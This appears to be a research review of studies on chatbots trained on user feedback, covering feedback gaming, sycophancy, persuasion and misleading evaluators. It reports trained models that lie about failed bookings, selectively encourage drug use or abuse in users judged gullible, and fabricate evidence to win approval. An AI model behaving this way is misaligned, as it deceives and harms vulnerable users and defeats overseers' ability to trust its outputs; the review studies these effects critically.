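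The simulated political users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. The original model already agreed with them a good deal, and training made it agree more. When a user suggested that political change sometimes requires violence, the trained chatbot agreed enthusiastically and praised Stalin. According to the researchers, only one of the four groups received particularly problematic replies, and much of this training therefore produced ordinary partisan flattery.

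The researchers measured these changes by having GPT‑4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the transcripts for harm, deception and similar qualities. For the advice environment, they counted how often users took the harmful action, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the wording.

The chatbots also behaved in much the same way on problems the researchers had held back from training, and the one trained to give advice lied consistently about failed bookings, which hadn't been part of its training. If this happens in real products, training a model on ratings of one feature could make it less honest in another.

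These simulated users mostly want the same thing throughout the conversation, unlike the users in the recommender simulations, whose tastes could change. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. Their experiment shows how a chatbot can learn to exploit people as they are, but not that it would learn to change them over months.

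### Picking out two users in a hundred

Many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist than have their addiction encouraged, so a therapy app whose users are all gameable is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. They wrote the rating instructions so that, for example, gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while other users would like it to tell them not to.

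The chatbot never saw these instructions, but each message came with a short "memory" of the user, which listed their age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that other users were independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

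The researchers wrote two almost identical situations for this chatbot to illustrate the difference. In both, a restaurant owner named Mateo had the same history and sent the same message, admitting that he had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and that he wanted to stop. One Mateo was receptive to feedback about the effects of his anger, and the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of it. The other was susceptible to the chatbot's suggestions and believed its advice was infallible. The chatbot told him that his staff and family were to blame, that he should yell at them more often, and that his wife should be more submissive. During training, the two kinds of user had entirely different histories and messages, so the chatbot had learned on its own which details mattered.

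Another version, trained with 10% gameable users, needed even less information about a user to change its advice. When a user with no memory entry asked whether to try methamphetamine, the chatbot advised strongly against it. When the researchers added an entry saying that the user was overly dependent on the chatbot and tended to treat its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug.

An example with invented numbers shows why training would produce this pattern. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 0.7 points and lowers any other user's by the same amount.

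| Who gets harmful replies | Effect on gameable users (2%) | Effect on other users (98%) | Change in the average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | +0.7 | −0.7 | −0.672 |
| Gameable users only | +0.7 | 0 | +0.014 |

Targeting adds only 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 points to the average. But only the mild limit on drift counteracts it in training, because the other users get the same replies as before and have no reason to lower their ratings. In the conversations where the harmful reply occurs, the advantage is still the full 0.7 points.

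A company would struggle to notice a difference of 0.014 in its average ratings, and if it did, it would see a small improvement. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, an A/B test would need about 80,000 rated conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Users without a label

The targeting result is less impressive if the chatbot only had to look for the word "gullible", so the researchers tested other ways of telling users apart, mostly at the suggestion of anonymous reviewers. In each follow-up, half of the users were gameable.

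In one experiment, the only difference in the memory between gameable users and the others was a favourite colour. Gameable users had lucky red armbands or red football boots, and the others had blue stress balls or painted seascapes. The chatbot learned to link colour with gameability faster than it had learned to link gullibility with it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so that it tried fewer harmful replies.

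The remaining tests had no memory section. When the gameable users' messages fairly obviously sought permission, the chatbot again learned quickly. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but did better after a second. In the last test, the researchers gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by continuing the conversation. It learned the harmful behaviour easily but often misjudged which group a user belonged to. In the published paper, the figures for the subtle and identical messages are the same: 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with everyone else.

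These tests are strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on an explicit label. But a chatbot can exploit gameable users much more easily when they make up half of all users than when they make up 2%. With the invented ratings above, a harmful reply earns a higher rating on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any hint that a particular user is one of them is enough. If 2% are, the odds start at 49 to 1 against, so the chatbot needs a clue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others.

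If the 75% and 20% rates carried over to a realistic population, with 2% gameable users, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with people who didn't want them, and the average rating would fall. Training would presumably make the chatbot more cautious until it acted only on strong clues. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to change with the share of gameable users. Their results are therefore evidence that a chatbot can target a small minority who give clear cues, or a large group who give faint ones, but they don't establish that it could find a hidden 2% from faint cues.

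The published paper reflects some of this caution. A 2024 version says that if as few as 2% of users are gameable, training "will" lead the model to target them selectively. The conference version says that it "can", depending partly on how easy those users are to identify. Real chatbots may have more information about users than a list of traits, but they need clues about what someone will rate highly, and people don't always reveal that.

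### Other models and longer conversations

The same training increased problematic behaviour in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, at all three sizes the researchers tried (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). They had spent less effort tuning the training for these models, so they regard the amounts of harm as lower bounds. The result shows that the problem isn't peculiar to Llama, and suggests that modest increases in size don't solve it. It doesn't show whether a much larger model with more thorough safety training would be as easy to corrupt. Such a model's safe behaviour might be harder to train away, but the model would also be better at reading people.

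Training on longer conversations, with up to ten steps of reward, was unstable and didn't make the chatbots significantly more harmful than training on one or two steps. The researchers blame their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as better methods appear. This is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

### What the researchers built in

The prompts for the simulated users ensured that harmful replies would be rewarded. The booking user disliked errors, the political user preferred replies that matched their ideology, and the advice user was emotional and rated replies according to how they felt. The study therefore tests whether a standard training method would find the rewarded behaviour, starting from a model whose safety training opposed it. It doesn't measure how many real people rate like the simulated users.

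Some of the prompts also made the harmful behaviour easier to find. Both kinds of therapy user hated replies that refused to engage or felt scripted, which counts against the refusals that safety training teaches. In the booking environment, the chatbot's instructions stated that the user wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The template for writing therapy users told Claude that the opening message should imply what the user wanted. In the 2% experiment, the chatbot could therefore often have recognized a gameable user from that message alone, although the two versions of Mateo show that the traits were enough for it to do so.

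Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. Booking systems don't fail every time, and taking up gambling or skipping medication doesn't reliably put people in a good mood. The lack of realism matters most in the advice environment, where manipulation earns high ratings because users enjoy the outcome. If half the users who took the risk had come back angry, the incentive to manipulate could have shrunk or reversed. The researchers reply that a chatbot might learn to recognize people likely to have a good experience in the short term and encourage only them, but concede that this would depend heavily on how predictable such experiences are.

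The simulated users were also unnaturally consistent. After Carroll's talk, an audience member asked whether how gameable people are depends on their state, such as hunger. Carroll answered that in the simulation it depended on fixed character traits. In real people it probably does vary with their state, and the same user may reward indulgence late at night and regret it the next morning. This would make the feedback signal noisier, but it would also mean that many more than 2% of users are gameable at some point.

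The simulation also rated every conversation, which no real product can do. If 2% of users are gameable and 1% of conversations get a rating, only one conversation in 5,000 is both rated and from a gameable user. That would be too few for a small product to learn from, but a service with ten million conversations a day would still collect 2,000 examples daily.

The harm judge, GPT‑4o-mini, is a less obvious problem. For milder problems such as overeating and overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it was also shown that the user was gullible. The researchers mention this to explain why measured harm levelled off at about 90% in the tests without a gullibility label. But in the mixed population, the judge might also have scored the same encouraging reply as harmful for a gullible user and harmless for another. This could exaggerate the measured targeting for the milder problems,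 but it can't explain the plain differences in the transcripts between replies to the two kinds of user.

Williams and colleagues defend their simulation mainly by arguing that it doesn't need to represent most people. If a small minority of users gives positive feedback to harmful replies, the chatbot may learn to identify and target them. They say the study shows that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, but that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real products. They didn't run such experiments because repeatedly deploying the chatbots and collecting ratings would be very expensive and might be unethical.

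This answers the objection that most people aren't like the simulated users. But it still assumes that a minority of real users are like them, and that those users show it clearly enough for a model to learn to identify them during training. A simulation can't establish either assumption.

### Later experiments with simulated users

Researchers also use simulated users to build better assistants. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated users ranging from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague or emotional ones and ones with a lasting personality. In one project it covers, the users made underspecified requests, and the assistant learned to ask clarifying questions only when necessary. Simulated feedback can teach good habits too, if the simulated users reward them. None of the projects described here tried to repeat the 2% experiment, so they neither confirm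 nor weaken the targeting result.

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) trains chatbots under incentives closer to those of a companion app. It uses a simulated user to find pairs of replies in which one leads to higher engagement than the other, then trains the chatbot to prefer the more engaging reply. In emotional support conversations, users count as engaged if they have fully expressed their thoughts and feelings by the end. In conversations about giving to charity, the score depends on how much the user agrees to donate, up to $2. A guilt trip and an honest appeal that raise the same sum would earn the same score. Neither score counts return visits, so the experiment doesn't test whether training for retention would teach a chatbot to make people dependent.

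A simulated user can be trained on real behaviour instead of following a prompt that researchers wrote. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains its simulator on large-scale logs of how people engaged with content. The simulator, built from a model with 8 billion parameters, predicted engagement better on average than a model from the same family nearly 30 times as large. Its predictions improved as the history it received for each user grew from 10 entries to 150. With a simulator like this, any reward for flattery would come from recorded behaviour, which would partly answer the complaint that Williams and colleagues wrote the gameable ratings themselves. But a chatbot trained against it could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, using tactics that wouldn't work on real people.

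It is hard to tell how serious such mistakes are. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies directly compare how simulated and human users behave in interactive settings, and warns that differences between them could bias results. The choice of simulator may also affect how well the finished assistant works with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) claims to be the first systematic study of this question.

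## Models trained for approval and then tested on people

Several research teams have optimized a model for approval or persuasion and then tested it on people. Their studies compare versions of the model with and without the optimization, so they can show what the optimization added, but the participants never supply feedback for another round of training. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, varied only the model's prompt when they tested people's reactions.

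### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote Python programs to solve difficult exercises. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

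They used three rewards, none of which was designed to encourage deception. Two came from reward models for question answering. One reward model learned from people who had judged similar answers and arguments without a time limit. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts and choose the better one, so its reward was close to ordinary user feedback. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its exercise. They based this on a pilot study in which people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

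The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
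|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judges of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions or exercises that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct outputs barely changed.

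The evaluators' 58.5% error rate was worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. In that condition, the error rate rose by much more than approval did, which implies that evaluators also rejected more of the right answers. Training seems to have made the arguments harder to judge, both for right answers and for wrong ones.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators found this code hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the code often passed even when it was wrong.

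The evaluators put in as much effort with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models directly on whether their output was correct. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

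The evidence is weaker for programming, where nine of the ten evaluators made more errors with the trained model but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators also worked under time limits, whereas a user who accepts a faulty program may discover the fault when it crashes the next day.

This is also an early result, from models that were small even by 2024 standards. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, though harder questions could bring the problem back. The later studies described here examine persuasion rather than correctness, so they broaden the evidence without repeating this test.

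### Sales pitches trained on simulated shoppers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

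The model wrote two messages about each item, and 20 personas played by GPT‑4o-mini chose between them. The personas included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the message that most personas preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the personas' comments. The model had instructions throughout to stay faithful to the source material.

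GPT‑4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
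| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The 188.6% increase is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. "Disinformation" is also defined narrowly here. GPT‑4o checked only whether a message introduced numbers that weren't in the source, so it would flag an accurate figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contained no number. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78.

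El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas that consisted only of demographic details such as age, education and income. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

These extra runs also show roughly how much the figures vary by chance. The untrained models' instructions don't mention the audience, so their rates should be about the same in both sets of experiments. But Qwen's initial rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one set and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Qwen's rate rose to 4.79% with both audiences, a larger change than this variation. Llama's fall is about as large as the variation, and many of the other changes are too small to mean much on their own.

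The paper's abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from the simpler method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the 14.0% figure comes from training with text feedback. "Sales" means how far the share of simulated choices exceeded an even split.

El and Zou tested only one of the trained models on people, the version of Llama that had learned to write sales pitches from text feedback. They showed participants 49 pairs of descriptions, one written before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. After excluding two people who failed attention checks, they had 38 participants, who favoured the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes the choices were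 independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

The result supports the use of simulated shoppers. Llama's advantage over an even split was 5.9 points in the simulation and 6.2 points with people, so what it had learned didn't work only on GPT‑4o-mini. But the human test doesn't confirm that people preferred deceptive pitches. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, only one or two of the 49 would have done so. Nearly all of the preference must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Participants also bought nothing, so a false claim couldn't disappoint them.

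Stronger optimization might still produce worse behaviour. These models were trained for a single pass on the better of only two messages per item, whereas Williams and colleagues ran several rounds and saw the harm grow.

### Selecting replies that change minds

A much larger experiment used changes in real people's opinions as the reward. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three studies of 19 models with 76,977 UK adults. Researchers instructed the models to argue for a position on a political issue, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

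The team used conversations from the first study to make models more persuasive in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the system selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged.

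Selecting among candidate replies raised the average persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Across several commercial models, selection added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for selection to help much.

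The models received persuasion prompts with and without the reward model, so its gains came on top of prompting. Changing the prompt could help by a similar amount. Across the three studies, a prompt that emphasized facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Selection with the reward model improved the Llama models by about 32% on average. The 51% increase from post-training reported in the abstract is a maximum.

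Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.89 points. A prompt could again have a larger effect. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT‑4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. Selected replies contained more claims, and conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. But when the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. The reward for changing opinions therefore seemed to favour replies with many claims, rather than lying as such, and it did not penalize false ones.

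Choosing from 12 replies also limits what optimization can find. If a strategy appears in one reply in 10,000, the chance that it is among 12 candidates is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^12 ≈ 0.12%.

Even if the reward model always chose it, it would appear in only about 12 of every 10,000 replies. Repeated updates to the model's weights could make it far more common. The experiment therefore measures the effect of fairly mild pressure and has little bearing on strategies that the original models almost never used.

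A larger difference appeared between two versions of GPT‑4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues think the versions were the same size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI's post-training methods are opaque, so the comparison can't show whether user feedback played any part.

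In a smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did update a model's weights. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused fewer requests than the original. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, mainly to remove its remaining refusals, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed earlier participants' ratings more than the other. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues.

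The model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained model. The final stage added only 0.03, which wasn't significant. This reverses the pattern in the UK study, where learning from examples achieved little and a reward based on people's reactions helped. But the two studies are hard to compare. The conspiracy-trained model may have written poorly, which would have left more room for good examples to improve it. The final stage also used a much lower learning rate than earlier stages, and the researchers chose its settings by checking whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive.

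Texts from GPT‑4 had no more effect than a neutral text, which is surprising because static messages from GPT‑4o moved people by 6.1 points in the UK study. The null result for preference optimization may therefore reflect this particular setup more than the method. Still, it shows that training on people's reactions doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Source of the reward | People tested | What the model knew about them | Outcome measured |
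|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Human judgements through a reward model, or simple program tests | 35 readers and 10 students | Nothing | Approval of right and wrong answers |
| El and Zou | 20 simulated personas | 38 online participants, for sales pitches only | Nothing | Preferred product description |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Earlier participants' changes of opinion, through a reward model | Online participants in the UK | Their side of the conversation and sometimes their views and background | Change of opinion and accuracy of claims |
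| Dalmiere and colleagues | Earlier participants' changes of opinion | 835 online participants in the US | A personal profile | Change of opinion |

The models in the first two studies had no information about the person judging them, so they couldn't have learned to pick out gameable users the way the simulated therapist did. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, the model received each reader's profile during the test. But the preference data contained only claims and arguments, so preference training gave the model no way to learn which arguments suit which people.

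Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing targeting. They trained a version of their reward model on participants' initial opinions, the reasons for those opinions, and nine other details such as age and party. They also tried personalized prompts and personalized fine-tuning. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across these methods, and no method added more than one point.

This is good evidence against large gains from targeting in political arguments. It may not apply to flattery or emotional support, where people's reactions probably differ more. Targeting worked in the therapy simulation because the two groups of users rated the same harmful reply in opposite ways. In the political conversations, people seem to have responded similarly to factual claims.

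The outcomes also differ in how close they are to manipulation. The question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues is the clearest case. An invented quotation deceives any reader it convinces, and training favoured more convincing inventions because they raised the score. The unreadable programs in the same paper are more ambiguous, because an evaluator can misjudge a program without the model saying anything misleading. The political chatbots mostly gave people reasons and evidence, and 81% of their claims were accurate, so much of their effect was ordinary persuasion. In the sales test, people may have just preferred better copywriting.

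### Why none of the studies closed the loop

A full test would let a group of people use a chatbot, train it on their feedback, give them the new version, and repeat this for several rounds, which would be expensive. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $1.50 to $3 per judgement, and considered human ratings too expensive to use directly as the training reward. At those rates, a single rating for each of the 76,800 starting situations in the simulated therapy experiment would cost between $115,000 and $230,000, and participants would still have to hold the conversations.

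Training on conversations with people also takes a lot of time. Conversations in the UK study lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them, enough to train one reward model, took roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time. By contrast, one of El and Zou's training runs took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. A study of slow effects would also have to keep the same people for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT‑4o remained, but they used the follow-up to measure how long the effect lasted, not to train the model further.

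A reward model makes training practical because one batch of judgements can serve for a whole run. But it can't learn how people react to a tactic missing from the batch, or how their reactions change when they meet the same tactic every day. Real users might tire of flattery. El and Zou point out that users could also draw on outside knowledge to penalize fabricated claims, which might reduce the harm. However, users who came to depend on a chatbot might rate it more highly over time.

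Research ethics would also be a serious obstacle. Committees at Oxford and MIT and a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the political persuasion experiments, and all participants gave informed consent. Reviewers can assess this type of study because the researchers can describe fairly well what the chatbot will do. In a full loop, the researchers would be looking for strategies they couldn't describe in advance, and the participants who revealed most might be the ones most easily harmed. Participants also can't fully agree to the risk unless they know that the chatbot may learn to flatter them, but knowing this will probably change how they rate it.

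Researchers could screen every new version before participants saw it, but strict screening would remove some of the behaviour they wanted to study. A safer compromise would be to run the loop for a limited number of sessions on low-stakes tasks, such as recommending films or summarizing articles. This could show whether and how quickly feedback gaming emerges with real raters, though it would reveal little about people who are lonely or addicted. Companies wouldn't need to recruit anyone, since they already collect ratings from returning users and run A/B tests on them.

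## What real users reward

The simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage addiction because Williams and colleagues had created simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. A chatbot trained on real ratings would learn the same thing only if some real people rate harmful influence more highly than a good answer. Companies can look for evidence of this in the ratings people leave in their products. These ratings come from users with a stake in the answer, but they don't show how the same users would have rated a different one. Experiments can compare answers directly, but they usually rely on paid participants and chatbots that researchers have told to flatter.

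### Conversations in which people may give up their own judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A chatbot could distort beliefs by agreeing that a user's relatives are spying on them, value judgements by declaring that a partner is toxic, and actions by writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

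The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. They compare the situation to seeing a doctor, who has power over a patient's treatment and over how the patient understands their illness, whether or not the doctor misuses that power.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with no real bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

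| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

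In a validation test, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because the later analysis flags conversations rated moderate or severe, so a one-level error can change whether a conversation is flagged. Mild belief cases are about four times as common as moderate ones. If the classifier wrongly rated one in ten mild cases as moderate, those errors would make up more than a third of the flagged belief cases.

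### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also sends the full text to Anthropic. The researchers ran their classifier on more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate among flagged conversations with the baseline rate among all rated conversations. They separately examined conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

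| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up rate if flagged | Thumbs-up rate if there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The low ratings in the last column partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases. The signs of distorted actions and value judgements often include regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs up. Distorted beliefs are more worrying because most of the users who adopted a false belief and acted on it went on believing it, so they had no reason to give a bad rating.

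Users choose whether to leave ratings, and Anthropic warns that those who do may differ from other users and probably over-report very good and very bad experiences. A rating also covers the whole conversation. Someone who exchanges 100 messages with a chatbot about a divorce may be grateful for most of them and give a thumbs up despite one reckless piece of advice. People who stay that long are also likely to be satisfied already. The researchers found the same pattern across all subject areas, so flagged conversations don't look popular only because coding failures lower the baseline.

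If the proportions in the December sample carry over, moderate cases also outnumber severe ones in the flagged group, by about 5 to 1 for beliefs, 10 to 1 for value judgements and 50 to 1 for actions. A moderate action case can be someone who keeps asking what to do about a few significant decisions, and some of the advice was presumably good. The group's high ratings may therefore be weak evidence of how users rate chatbots in severe cases.

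Most importantly, nobody knows how these users would have rated a better answer. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of all rated conversations and 85% of flagged ones get a thumbs up, but users in the flagged conversations would have given a thumbs up to 90% of more careful answers. The flagged conversations would be rated above average, yet training on ratings of both kinds of answer would discourage the harmful ones. Training depends on how ratings differ between possible answers to the same person, which the Claude data can't show. The ratings do show that users in these conversations don't generally notice the problem and give a thumbs down.

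The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data also rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This could have happened because models drifted towards whatever users reward, because users became more willing to confide in them, or because complaints about basic errors fell, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't attribute it to a single cause. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which fits poorly with the idea that user feedback was steadily making them worse.

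### Whether a reward model would object

Developers don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such a model could offset bad incentives from user ratings if it gave disempowering answers low scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, such as by asking the AI to decide a moral question. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 labelled each answer as disempowering or not. An answer that redirected the user to their own values would not count as disempowering.

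The test used best-of-N sampling, which scores N answers with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimization pressure. Suppose a share q of all answers is disempowering. A reward model that always scores these answers below the others selects one only if all N are disempowering, which has probability qᴺ. A model that always scores them above the others selects one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If the scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the probability is q, whatever N is. With q at 50% and N at 4, the three probabilities are 6%, 94% and 50%.

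Anthropic's reward model behaved much like the indifferent one. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The model could still have favored such answers on some prompts and disfavored them on others, which the average would hide. The researchers also found that the labels were noisy. Sometimes two answers with the same advice got different labels only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

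The researchers point out that this result is milder than the thumbs data would suggest. It fits the view that a reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness is harder to game than users' own ratings. But a reward model that is indifferent to disempowering answers offers little protection if a developer adds a second signal, such as thumbs up, that favours them even slightly.

*Who's in Charge?* cites an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023), for the point that human feedback can encourage sycophancy.

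### Giving different people different answers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the missing-comparison problem by randomly assigning people to sycophantic or disapproving replies. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict that someone had posted to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read one reply and answered questions as the poster. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

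The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust).

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
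| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had got a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got a sycophantic one. In these imagined conflicts, sycophantic replies therefore made people less likely to make amends for something most outsiders thought was wrong, yet still got better ratings, which is the combination feedback gaming requires.

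In the live chat experiment in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT‑4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and another to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". After eight rounds, people whose chatbot had condemned their behaviour rated its replies less than half a point lower, on average, than did people whose chatbot had taken their side. The experiment shows that people like agreement more than condemnation, but doesn't show whether they like it more than tactful honesty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as implicit agreement.

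The live chat results are also hard to interpret because the participants' own conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and no forum had voted on who was at fault. Some participants were probably in the right, and in those cases the agreeable chatbot gave the better answer and deserved its rating.

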